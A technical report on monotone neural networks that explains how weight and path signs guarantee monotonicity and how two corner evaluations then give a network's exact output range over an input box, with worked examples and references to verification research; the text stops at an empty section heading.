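# Monotone neural networks: weight-sign conditions and exact output ranges from corner evaluations

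## Background: networks, input boxes and output ranges

A monotone neural network is one whose output never falls when one of its inputs rises and the others stay fixed. Some applications require this behaviour. For example, a credit risk score should not fall when an applicant's debt rises. Monotonicity also makes it easier to find the smallest and largest outputs a network can produce over a region of inputs, which takes a great deal of computation for neural networks in general.

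### How a feedforward network computes

A feedforward network takes a list of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and passes it through a sequence of layers. In the notation of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, z₀ = x is the input and layer i computes

zᵢ = σᵢ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ).

Here Wᵢ is a matrix of weights, bᵢ is a vector of biases, and σᵢ is the activation, a function that usually acts on each entry separately. The last vector is the output f(x). Each entry of zᵢ is the value of one unit, or neuron, and the units between the input and the output are called hidden units. Training sets the weights and biases from data, and verification starts once they are all known.

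The most common activation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Without activations, the layers would reduce to a single linear formula. Albarghouthi (2021) explains in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that a network with activations can approximate any continuous function. ReLU and the sigmoid never decrease, and Liu and colleagues assume the same of every activation in their survey.

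Throughout this report, row k of the first weight matrix W₁ holds the weights that enter unit k of the first layer, and column j holds the weights that leave input j. Before its activation, unit k therefore computes wₖ₁x₁ + … + wₖₙxₙ + bₖ. Bollig (2026) uses the same layout in *Verification of Neural Networks*. Some authors put the index of the sending unit first, which swaps the rows and columns, so anyone who reads signs off a stored matrix has to check its layout first.

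A small network from Bollig's lecture notes shows the pieces at work. It has two inputs, three hidden ReLU units, one output without an activation, and no biases:

| | Weight from x₁ | Weight from x₂ | Weight to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Hidden unit 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden unit 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The output is ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). The last two terms sum to x₂, so the network computes max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which is the larger of x₁ and x₂. Column 1 of W₁ is (1, 0, 0) and column 2 is (−1, 1, −1).

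### Input boxes, exact ranges and enclosures

An input box is the set of inputs in which each coordinate xⱼ lies between a lower limit lⱼ and an upper limit uⱼ. A corner of the box is a point at which every coordinate equals its lower or upper limit. Boxes arise when each input has its own tolerance. For example, a sensor reading may be off by a known amount, or each pixel of an image may change by at most ε. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the danger of small pixel changes with a picture of a dog. A network classifies the original correctly but gives a 62% probability of "automobile" to a copy that differs by at most 0.05 at each pixel.

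The exact range of an output is the interval from the smallest to the largest value it takes on the box. An enclosure is any interval guaranteed to contain the exact range. For example, when both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the exact range of Bollig's maximum network is [0, 1]. If we bound each hidden unit separately, the first and second can each be anything from 0 to 1, and the third is always 0. Adding these limits gives [0, 2], a valid enclosure that is twice as wide as the exact range. It is too wide because the first unit reaches 1 only when x₂ = 0 and the second only when x₂ = 1, so no single input brings both to 1.

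Verification means checking whether every input in the box gives an acceptable output. Liu and colleagues write this as the claim that x ∈ X implies f(x) ∈ Y, where X is the set of inputs and Y the set of acceptable outputs. This is narrower than checking whether the network is correct. As Albarghouthi points out, nobody can write down mathematically what it takes to recognise a cat, but one can write down that small changes to a picture should not change its label, or that a robot should stay under a speed limit. When the property is a limit on the output, the exact range is enough to decide whether it holds. Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a controller that might command a car's throttle beyond its rated limits. If the range of the command lies inside those limits, this failure cannot happen.

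A single bad input refutes the claim, but a proof has to cover infinitely many inputs. An enclosure can provide that proof because it contains all actual outputs, so if the whole enclosure is acceptable, they are all acceptable too. *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* (2021) therefore computes an enclosure where the exact output set cannot be obtained. If part of the enclosure is unacceptable, the result is inconclusive, because that part may contain no actual outputs.

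Another small example from Zhang and colleagues shows how much the width of an enclosure matters. They took a network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and asked whether the score for one label minus the score for the other is always above zero. Three ways of approximating the sigmoid gave three enclosures of that difference: [−0.079, 6.073], [0.177, 5.817] and [0.307, 5.693]. The second and third prove the property, but the first leaves it undecided because it extends below zero.

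A verification method is sound if it reports that a property holds only when it does. A sound method is complete if it also never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation where there is none. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the annual competition for verification tools scores answers. A correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points.

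### Why the exact range is hard to compute

The obvious method, evaluating the network at the corners of the box and keeping the smallest and largest results, fails for two separate reasons.

A box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, because each coordinate has two limits. That is 1,024 corners for ten inputs, about a million for twenty, and roughly 10²³⁶ for a 28-by-28-pixel image, which is too many to evaluate.

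The extremes of a general network need not lie at any corner of the input box. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use a network with one input that computes ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½. On the box from 0 to 1, its value is 0 at both corners and −½ in the middle, so the output would look constant if we evaluated only the corners.

Knowing that the maximum lies at a corner does not always make it easy to find. Soltanalian (2026) gives an example in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*. Take a graph, which is a set of points with edges joining some pairs of them. Give each point i an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and let the network add up |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all the edges. This takes two ReLU units per edge, because |xᵢ − xⱼ| = ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ). With the other inputs fixed, the sum is a convex function of xᵢ, so moving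 xᵢ to at least one of its limits does not lower the sum. Doing this for each input in turn leads to a corner, so the maximum is attained at a corner. A corner divides the points into a group at 0 and a group at 1, and the output counts the edges between the groups. For four points joined in a ring, the maximum is 4, and only two of the sixteen corners attain it. For a general graph, finding the best division is the MaxCut problem, for which no fast method is known. The output weights in this network are all positive, and the difficulty comes from the mixed signs in the first layer, where each edge gives an input a weight of 1 into one unit and −1 into the other.

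MaxCut is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a short certificate makes a "yes" quick to check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues argued that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets one set of linear constraints and produces an output that meets another. They translated each logical formula into a network that was meant to have such an input exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. The claim was right, but the proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange repaired. They showed, for example, that a component meant to force each input close to 0 or 1 allows every value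 between 0 and 1. They replaced it with the one-input network above, which equals 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1.

They also showed that the problem is hard even with one hidden layer, one output and the box [0, 1]ⁿ. For a formula with n variables, their network adds up |xᵢ − ½| over all inputs and subtracts a penalty for each unsatisfied clause. The total is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every penalty is zero. A fast way to compute the upper end of the exact range would therefore give a fast way to decide whether the formula has a solution. A version with more layers remains hard when every weight and bias is either zero, one fixed negative value or one fixed positive value.

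Strictly speaking, these results are about searching for a bad input. Verification is the complementary task of proving that none exists, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) therefore classes it as coNP-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer. No fast method is known for either task.

The problem stays hard in several cases that might seem easier. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that the problem remains NP-complete for networks only four units wide, with inputs from a convex part of [0, 1]⁴. A box with four inputs has only sixteen corners, so the difficulty here comes from depth. Soltanalian shows that, under a standard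 assumption, no exact method is fast on average for every starting network when a little random noise is added to the weights, so the hardness does not depend on delicately balanced weights.

All of this describes worst cases. Soltanalian says explicitly that the theorem does not make typical trained networks hard, and analysis is easier in practice than the theory suggests. A ReLU unit is either on or off, and once every unit's state is fixed, the network is linear and easy to analyse. In the worst case, a solver has to check 2ᵐ combinations for m units. Katz and colleagues nevertheless proved several properties of prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each, because their search could ignore many of the units. The tools have improved every year since, but Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as "an open problem". A user with an arbitrary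 network cannot know in advance whether computing the exact range will take seconds or an impractically long time.

### Monotone functions

A function f is monotone in input j if raising xⱼ, with the other inputs fixed, raises f or leaves it unchanged. It is decreasing in input j if doing so lowers f or leaves it unchanged. Many functions are neither. For example, |x − ½| falls and then rises between 0 and 1. Monotonicity also depends on the region, since the same function is monotone on the smaller box from ½ to 1.

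A function is monotone in all its inputs if x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y), where x ≤ y means that no coordinate of x exceeds the matching coordinate of y. This is the form that *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses. It follows from monotonicity in each input separately, by changing one coordinate at a time. With two inputs,

f(x₁, x₂) ≤ f(y₁, x₂) ≤ f(y₁, y₂).

A credit model might compute a risk score from an applicant's debt and number of missed payments. If the score is monotone in both, an applicant with more debt and more missed payments than another never gets a lower score. If one applicant has more debt and the other has more missed payments, monotonicity does not determine which score is higher, because neither list of inputs is below the other in every coordinate.

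If we also include income, the score should move the other way, falling as income rises. We can make the score monotone by replacing income with s = −income, because when s rises, income falls and the score does not fall. The change of sign also swaps the limits, so an income between 20,000 and 50,000 becomes a value of s between −50,000 and −20,000.

Inside the network, the same step multiplies one column of W₁ by −1. A unit that computes ReLU(3 × debt − 2 × income) becomes ReLU(3 × debt + 2 × s), which has the same value for every applicant. Flipping the signs of an input and its column leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so a network that is monotone in some inputs and decreasing in the others can always be rewritten as one that is monotone in every input.

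The signs of a network's weights can guarantee that it is monotone, and checking them takes no search over inputs. A monotone network reaches its smallest and largest outputs over an input box at two corners known in advance, so two evaluations give the exact range.

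## Checking from the weight signs that a network is monotone

A network with one hidden layer and one output computes

y = Σₖ vₖ σ(Σⱼ Wₖⱼ xⱼ + bₖ) + c.

Here W and the bₖ are the first layer's weights and biases, vₖ is the weight from hidden unit k to the output, c is the output's bias, and σ is an activation that never decreases. The output is monotone in xⱼ if vₖWₖⱼ ≥ 0 for every hidden unit k.

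To prove this, suppose xⱼ increases while the other inputs stay fixed. Because vₖWₖⱼ ≥ 0, vₖ and Wₖⱼ are either both at least zero or both at most zero. If both are at least zero, the sum inside unit k does not fall, so neither its activation nor the term vₖσ(…) falls. If both are at most zero, the sum does not rise, so the activation does not rise, and multiplying by vₖ reverses the direction, so the term still does not fall. Since no term falls, y does not fall.

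The proof uses no derivatives, so it covers ReLU, which has no derivative at zero, and activations that jump, such as a step from 0 to 1. The biases can have any sign, and the sizes of the weights do not matter.

If every vₖ is positive, the condition is that column j of W has no negative entry. If the column has no positive entry, y is decreasing in xⱼ, by the same proof with the directions swapped. If the column has both positive and negative entries, the signs alone don't determine whether y is monotone in xⱼ.

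The following network will serve as an example from here on:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂ + 1)

y = h₁ + 2h₂ − 1

The output weights, 1 and 2, are positive. The entries of column 1, (2, 1), are positive and those of column 2, (−1, −3), are negative, so y is increasing in x₁ and decreasing in x₂. For example, y = −0.5 when both inputs are 0.5. Raising x₁ to 1 increases y to 1.5, and then raising x₂ to 1 reduces y to 0.

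### Deeper networks

The simplest version for deep networks allows negative weights only in the first layer. If column j of the first matrix has no negative entry, raising xⱼ cannot lower any unit in the first hidden layer. Every later layer has non-negative weights, so raising xⱼ cannot lower any later unit or the output either. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, breaks the argument into three facts: a layer with non-negative weights preserves the order of its inputs, an activation that never decreases also preserves order, and so does any sequence of order-preserving steps.

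In *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023) build networks this way. The user marks each input 1, −1 or 0. The first layer replaces the weights on inputs marked 1 with their absolute values, makes those on inputs marked −1 non-positive, and leaves those on inputs marked 0 unchanged. All later weights are non-negative. An input marked 0 can affect the output in any way, and the network is still guaranteed to be monotone in the others. Runje and Shankaranarayana trace the basic idea of constraining the signs to a 1993 paper by Archer and Wang.

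The inputs can also enter at later layers. Holthusen and Kuhl (2025), in *A Complement to Neural Networks for Anisotropic Inelasticity at Finite Strains*, use such a network to model materials that do not spring back fully after being deformed. Their monotone inputs feed directly into every layer through non-negative weights. The other inputs may rescale these weights, but a ReLU keeps the scaling factors non-negative. Fixing the other inputs therefore leaves a network with non-negative weights, so the proof still applies.

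Later layers can also have negative weights, as long as the reversals they cause cancel out. A layer with only non-positive weights turns a rise in its inputs into a fall in its outputs, and a second such layer turns that fall back into a rise. In *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) point out that a network made of an even number of such layers is therefore monotone.

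The general condition depends on the signs of paths, where a path is a chain of nonzero weights from one input through the hidden units to one output. A path's sign is the product of the signs of its weights. An input and an output are sign-consistent if all paths between them have the same sign. The output is nondecreasing in that input if all the paths are positive and nonincreasing if they are all negative. If there are no paths, the input has no effect on the output.

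The proof again follows a change in xⱼ forward through the layers. Suppose that all paths from xⱼ to y are positive, and let u be any unit on one of them. All paths from xⱼ to u must have the same sign, because two paths of opposite sign, continued along the same route to y, would give two paths from xⱼ to y of opposite sign. This shared sign is the sign of u. When xⱼ increases, units with a positive sign do not fall and units with a negative sign do not rise, because every change that reaches a unit pushes it in the direction of its sign. The output has a positive sign, so it does not fall.

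In the example network, the two paths from x₁ to y have weight products 2 × 1 = 2 and 1 × 2 = 2, and the two from x₂ have products −1 × 1 = −1 and −3 × 2 = −6. Each input's products share a sign, so both inputs are sign-consistent with y.

Wendin, Larsson and Altafini (2025), in *Computing frustration and near-monotonicity in deep neural networks*, call a network structurally balanced if we can give every input, hidden unit and output a sign so that positive weights join units of equal sign and negative weights join units of opposite sign. They prove that in a balanced network, every output is either increasing or decreasing in each input.

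For a network with several outputs, balance is a stronger condition than sign-consistency. For example, the outputs y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂ are each sign-consistent with both inputs, because only one path joins each input to each output. But no choice of signs balances the network, because y₁ requires x₁ and x₂ to have the same sign and y₂ requires them to have opposite signs. Checking one output at a time is therefore better.

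### Labelling the units layer by layer

A deep network has too many paths to list. One with five hidden layers of 100 units and a single output has 100⁵, or ten billion, paths from each input. The following procedure finds the same answer by looking at each weight once. It uses four labels: "rises" (the unit never falls when xⱼ rises), "falls" (the unit never rises when xⱼ rises), "no effect" and "undetermined".

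1. Give xⱼ the label "rises" and every other input the label "no effect".
2. For each unit in the next layer, collect the labels that arrive through nonzero weights. A positive weight passes on the sender's label. A negative weight swaps "rises" and "falls" and leaves the other two labels alone.
3. Ignore every "no effect". If nothing else arrived, the unit has no effect to pass on and keeps that label. If all the remaining labels are "rises", the unit gets "rises", and if they are all "falls", it gets "falls". Any other mixture gives "undetermined".
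4. Repeat the last two steps for each layer until the output has a label.

Biases and activations don't change the labels. In the example network, starting from x₁ gives "rises" at h₁, h₂ and y, and starting from x₂ gives "falls" at all three. If the network had another output, z = h₁ − h₂, then starting from x₁ would give z "rises" through h₁ and "falls" through h₂, so z would be undetermined.

For one input, the procedure takes about as much computation as evaluating the network once. The network with five hidden layers has ten billion paths, but only 40,200 weights matter for a given input. Repeating the procedure for n inputs takes about as much computation as n evaluations.

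We can also run the check backwards, starting with the label "rises" on the output and working back through the weights to label each unit by its effect on that output. One backward pass labels every input for one output, so a classifier with 784 pixels and ten scores needs ten backward passes instead of 784 forward ones.

A network W₂ReLU(W₁x) can fail to be monotone even if W₂W₁ has no negative entry, because each entry adds up the products of several paths, and a large positive product can outweigh a negative one. For example, f(x) = 2ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has path products 2 and −1, which add up to 1, but f falls from 1 to 0 as x goes from −1 to 0. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) correctly describes the check in terms of path signs, but then wrongly says that a network passes if W₂W₁ has no negative entry.

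We can fix the shortcut by multiplying the matrices twice, once as they are and once with every weight replaced by its absolute value. An entry is the same in both products exactly when none of its paths is negative. In the example just given, the results are 1 and 3, which differ because of the negative path. This method works at any depth, but rounding errors can make the comparison unreliable, so the labels are safer in practice.

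A weight of −0.000001 makes an input undetermined just as a weight of −1 does. Setting such a small weight to zero may let the network pass the check, but the guarantee then applies only to the altered network, so that is the network that has to be used.

### Flipping the sign of a hidden unit

Two networks can compute the same function and have different signs in their matrices, because we can reverse the sign of a hidden unit without changing the output. Suppose a unit receives z and contributes vσ(z) to the next layer. Multiply its incoming weights and bias by −1, so that it receives −z. Replace its activation by the reflected activation σ*(t) = −σ(−t), and multiply v by −1. The contribution is now

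(−v) × σ*(−z) = (−v) × (−σ(z)) = vσ(z),

which is what it was before. The reflected activation never decreases either, because turning a graph by 180 degrees about the origin keeps a rising curve rising.

What the reflected activation looks like depends on σ:

- For tanh, it is tanh again, because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t). The flip only changes weights and biases.
- For the sigmoid, it is the sigmoid minus 1. The next layer's bias can absorb the constant, so the activation can stay the same here too.
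- For ReLU, it is min(t, 0), which keeps negative numbers and replaces positive ones with zero. A network with a flipped ReLU unit therefore needs two kinds of activation.

Sartor and colleagues prove that two adjacent layers with non-positive weights are equivalent to two layers with non-negative weights and the reflected activation between them.

A flip changes the sign of one weight before the unit and one after it on every path through the unit, so no path changes its sign. Flips therefore cannot make a network sign-consistent, but they can make sign-consistency easier to see. Consider

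h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

g = min(−x₁ + 3x₂ − 1, 0)

y = h₁ − 2g − 1.

The columns (2, −1) and (−1, 3) both appear to have mixed signs. But g has a negative output weight, and flipping g gives ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂ + 1) with an output weight of 2, which is the example network again.

The same step works for any network with one output that is sign-consistent with all its inputs. We first remove the units that do not affect the output, and fold those that do not depend on any input into the biases. We then run the backward pass and flip every hidden unit labelled "falls". The output now rises with every hidden unit, so every weight after the first layer is non-negative, and each column of the first matrix has a single sign. The path condition therefore admits only functions that the simple deep construction can also represent, provided that the construction may use reflected activations. Designers of sign-constrained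 networks use the same activations so that their networks can represent more functions.

A hidden unit with an undetermined label, which a flip cannot fix, can be split in two. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) introduced this step, and *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) does it in one backward pass. Both copies keep all the incoming weights and the bias. The first copy keeps the outgoing weights through which the unit raises the output, and the second keeps those through which it lowers the output. In the 2022 paper's example, a unit has outgoing weights of 2 and −1 to two units that raise the output, and 4 to a unit that lowers it. The first copy keeps the 2, and the second keeps the −1 and the 4.

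The new network computes the same function and is at most twice as large, and every hidden unit has a definite label. However, an input that fed the original unit now feeds both copies with the same weight, so it still has paths of both signs and stays undetermined. Liu, Xing and colleagues split units to speed up verification. Once each unit has a label, they can merge units with the same label into a smaller network whose output is never below the original's, so if the smaller network stays under a limit, the original does too. Their method cut verification time by up to 86.3%.

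### Monotone networks that fail the check

Sign-consistency is sufficient for monotonicity but not necessary. For example, the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) clips x to the interval from 0 to 1, so it is monotone even though its two paths have opposite signs. The negative path becomes active only when x exceeds 1, where it exactly cancels the slope of the positive path and keeps the function constant at 1.

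Doubling the second term of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) gives ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 1), which has the same weight signs and biases but decreases after x = 1. A test that uses only the signs therefore can't distinguish the two functions. It must also account for the sizes of the weights and which units are active together.

Bollig's network for computing the larger of two numbers fails the sign check in the same way. Its paths from x₂ have signs −, + and +, so the direction of x₂'s effect is undetermined, even though raising x₂ never lowers the larger of the two numbers.

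A label can also be correct but weaker than it could be. Wang, Gao and Pajic (2020), in *Deep Learning for Stable Monotone Dynamical Systems*, give the example of a unit that computes max(x, 1) and feeds a second unit. The second unit negates this value and returns the larger of the result and 1. The only path is negative, so the label is "falls". But the output is always 1, so it is also monotone in the nondecreasing sense.

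Such failures are common in networks trained without sign constraints. Liu, Han and colleagues trained networks with a penalty for falling outputs and then proved by optimisation that they were monotone in the required inputs. They counted the paths in four of these networks:

| Network | Paths | Negative paths | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 42,972 | 43% |
| B | 400 | 113 | 28% |
| C | 160 | 47 | 29% |
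| D | 50,000 | 21,344 | 43% |

All four would fail the sign check. An "undetermined" label is therefore no evidence that an output ever falls. Finding out whether one does requires one of the more compute-intensive tests that examine how the network behaves.

Networks trained without regard to monotonicity usually fall far short of this condition. Wendin and colleagues tested seven pretrained image classifiers, including versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet18, by searching for the set of flips that minimized the share of weight with the wrong sign. They call this minimum share the frustration. It is 0 for a balanced network and about 0.5 for one with random weights, and it was about 0.4 for the trained networks. Finding the best set of flips is as hard as MaxCut, so they used an approximate search, and the true values may be somewhat lower. Testing whether the frustration is exactly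 zero is easy, because a single contradiction between signs shows that it is not.

The trained networks tended towards monotonicity. When Wendin and colleagues changed images in the direction that their search had found, the scores moved together more often than in randomly weighted networks. But this tendency cannot guarantee a limit on the output. Anyone who wants to rely on the sign check will normally have to build the network to pass it.

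### Layers that preserve the argument

Practical networks contain more than weights and activations. The labelling procedure extends to any component that never lowers its output when one of its inputs rises:

| Component | Why it preserves the argument | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, softplus (log(1 + eᶻ)) | They never decrease | None |
| Convolution | It is a layer whose matrix repeats a few weights many times | The weights need the right signs, as in any layer |
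| Max pooling | The largest of several numbers does not fall when one of them rises | None |
| Average pooling | It is a sum with equal positive weights | None |
| Residual sum, x + g(x) | The direct connection is a path with weight 1 | g must not fall when x rises |
| Batch normalisation | After training, it multiplies each unit by a fixed scale and adds a constant | The scale must be positive |

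The condition on residual sums matters. If g is decreasing, the direct connection carries "rises" and g carries "falls", so the sum is undetermined.

Batch normalisation rescales each unit using averages over the training data. After training, these averages are fixed, and a negative learned scale swaps the labels "rises" and "falls", just as a negative weight does. Wang and colleagues trained networks with non-negative weights to predict the populations of cooperating species and the concentrations in a chain of biochemical reactions, but left batch normalisation unconstrained to make training easier. The predictions were monotone at most test points, and Wang and colleagues attribute the occasional violations to the batch normalisation. They considered these violations tolerable for their purpose, but even one means that the guarantee of monotonicity no longer holds.

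Dropout switches off random units during training and sometimes during use. Tan notes that this only multiplies non-negative weights by non-negative constants, so each resulting network is still monotone.

The argument also applies to networks that process sequences step by step. Tan's credit model takes a borrower's history of exposures, such as monthly balances, and updates a discounted total and a running maximum. At each step, it multiplies the total by a factor between 0 and 1, then adds a non-decreasing function of the new exposure. Both quantities are monotone in every past exposure, because the total uses only positive factors and sums, and the other uses only a maximum. Tan excludes the variance, the trend and the time since the last limit breach from the score because a larger exposure can lower each of them.

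### Layers that break it

**GELU and SiLU.** These activations, which are common in recent networks, fall before they rise. SiLU multiplies z by the sigmoid of z. It is close to zero for very negative z and falls to its minimum, about −0.28, near z = −1.28. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and its minimum is about −0.17, near z = −0.75. Each activation decreases as z rises toward the point where its minimum occurs, so a positive weight no longer guarantees that the unit's output rises with its input. If the limits on the inputs keep z above that point, the activation never decreases, and the argument still holds for that input box.

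**Layer normalisation** takes all the values that describe one position in a sequence, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The mean and standard deviation come from the current input, so raising one value changes the results for all the others. For example, (0, 0, 3) becomes about (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41). Raising the first value to 3 gives about (0.71, −1.41, 0.71), so the second and third results fall although no input fell. Before any learned scale and shift, the results always add up to zero, so one can rise only if another falls. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes the results as always lying on an ellipsoid.

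A function that acts on each value separately avoids this problem. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) compares such functions that only rise or only fall with ones that have a hump or oscillate. In tests on an image model, it identifies monotonicity as a key property for effective learning. A function that only rises would leave the labels unchanged, and one that only falls would swap them.

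**Softmax.** Classifiers often use softmax to turn scores into probabilities. It exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to one (*From Classical to Topological Neural Networks Under Uncertainty*, 2026). Raising one score therefore lowers the probability of every other class, and a probability can fall even if all the scores are monotone in an input. For example, the scores x and 2x both rise with x, but the probability of the first class is 1/(1 + eˣ), which falls. Runje and Shankaranarayana list softmax among the possible final steps of their networks. With several classes, the sign guarantee then applies only to the scores, not to the probabilities. A network with one score and a final sigmoid does not have this problem, because the sigmoid never decreases.

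**Attention.** In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, attention averages values from different positions in a sequence, using attention weights that come from a softmax. If two positions have values 0 and 10 and equal attention weights, the average is 5. If a change in the input then raises the first value to 1 and its attention weight to ¾, the average drops to ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 10 = 3.25, although neither value fell. Checking the signs of the weight matrices cannot rule out such a drop.

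A transformer can still contain monotone parts. *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026) replaces the feedforward sublayers of the language model T5-small, which held about 24 million of its roughly 60 million parameters. Each new sublayer applies a fixed linear map, passes the result through a network with non-negative weights, maps the output back and adds it to the sublayer's input. Attention and normalisation remain unconstrained, so the sign argument applies to the small networks inside the sublayers but does not show that the model's output is monotone in its input.

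## Computing the exact output range from two corners

Suppose that across an input box, a network's output f is monotone in some inputs and decreasing in all the others. Two corners then determine its range. The low corner, a, takes the lower limit lⱼ of each input in which f is monotone and the upper limit uⱼ of each input in which f is decreasing. The high corner, b, takes the opposite limits. For every point x in the box,

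f(a) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(b).

To prove that f(a) ≤ f(x), we start at a and change one coordinate at a time to its value in x, reaching x after n steps. A coordinate in which f is nondecreasing starts at its lower limit and can only move up, and one in which f is nonincreasing starts at its upper limit and can only move down, so f never falls. The same argument from x to b proves that f(x) ≤ f(b). Every point along the way lies in the box, so f's behavior outside it does not matter.

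Both a and b are in the box, so f(a) and f(b) are actual outputs of the network, and no narrower interval contains all its outputs. If f is continuous, as it is with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh units, it also takes every value in between, because the output changes without jumps along the straight line from a to b. A network with step activations may skip some values, but f(a) and f(b) are still its smallest and largest outputs.

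### The procedure and its cost

1. Label each input "rises" or "falls" from the weight signs. An input with the label "no effect" can take either limit.
2. Write down the low corner and the high corner.
3. Evaluate the network at both. The two outputs are the ends of the exact range.

The labels depend only on the network, so a new box requires only the last two steps. This takes two evaluations, or forward passes, however many inputs there are. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) compares this with other methods for a network with κ layers of at most n units. Two forward passes take time proportional to n²κ. Methods that enclose each activation between straight lines and trace the bounds of every unit back to the input take time proportional to n³κ².

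If a few inputs are undetermined, the others can still be set to their limits, because the proof moves one coordinate at a time. The search then only has to cover the undetermined inputs.

The example network from the previous section computes y = h₁ + 2h₂ − 1, with h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂ + 1). It rises with x₁ and falls with x₂. When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the low corner is therefore (0, 1) and the high corner is (1, 0):

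| Corner (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), low | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 0), high | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The exact range is [−1, 5]. If we forget that y falls with x₂ and use the corners with all lower limits and all upper limits, we get 1 and 0 (last two rows), which miss most of the range.

For a smaller box, suppose two sensors both read 0.5 and each may be off by up to 0.1. The low corner is (0.4, 0.6), where y = −0.8, and the high corner is (0.6, 0.4), where y = 0.6. The readings give y = −0.5, so the output can be up to 0.3 lower or 1.1 higher than that.

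### What goes wrong without monotonicity

On the box from 0 to 2, the function ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 1) from the previous section equals 0 at both ends and 1 at x = 1. Evaluating it only at the two corners would give the range [0, 0], but the exact range is [0, 1].

If the output is not monotone in every input, the two-corner method can give an interval that is too narrow, and someone relying on that interval can approve a network whose output breaks its limit. Anyone using the method therefore has to establish first that the output is nondecreasing or nonincreasing in each input.

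The proof requires the network to be monotone, but the weight signs don't have to establish this. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is monotone but fails the sign check, and its values at 0 and 2 still give the correct range on [0, 2], which is [0, 1]. The method also works for Bollig's network, which computes the larger of two numbers.

### Several outputs

Different outputs may need different corners. For example, if y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, with both inputs between 0 and 1, then y₁ ranges from 0 at (0, 0) to 2 at (1, 1), while y₂ ranges from −1 at (0, 1) to 1 at (1, 0). A network with m outputs needs at most 2m evaluations, and two are enough if increasing each input moves all the outputs in the same direction.

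Together, the ranges form the smallest box that contains every output vector, which Fingerhut and colleagues call the interval hull. Most such boxes also contain vectors that the network cannot produce. In the example, the box has an area of 4, but the outputs fill only a diamond with an area of 2. The point (2, 1) is in the box, but producing it would take x₁ = 1.5, which is outside the input range. The box is enough to check each output against its own limit, but comparing outputs, for example to see which class has the higher score, calls for the range of their difference.

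### Input sets that are not boxes

If the possible inputs do not form a box, we can still put a box around them and evaluate its two corners. The resulting range contains every possible output, because the box contains every possible input, but it may be too wide because the corners may not be possible inputs.

One common case is a Euclidean ball, which limits the total size of a change instead of the change to each input. If f is the sum of n inputs and the ball has radius r, f can change by at most r√n. The surrounding box lets every input change by r at once, so f can change by rn. For 784 pixels, the output range computed from the box is therefore 28 times as wide as the exact range over the ball.

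Inputs may also depend on each other. Suppose both inputs of the example network come from the same sensor, so x₁ = x₂ = x. The output is then ReLU(x) + 2ReLU(1 − 2x) − 1, which falls from 1 to −0.5 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then rises to 0 at x = 1. Its exact range is [−0.5, 1], compared with [−1, 5] for the whole box. The output is no longer monotone in x, because raising x raises both an input that increases y and one that decreases it.

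The range remains exact when only some points in the box are allowed as inputs, as long as both corners are among them. For example, if the inputs and their limits must all be whole numbers, both corners are allowed, so the smallest and largest outputs are the same as for the full box.

### Interval bound propagation gives the same answer

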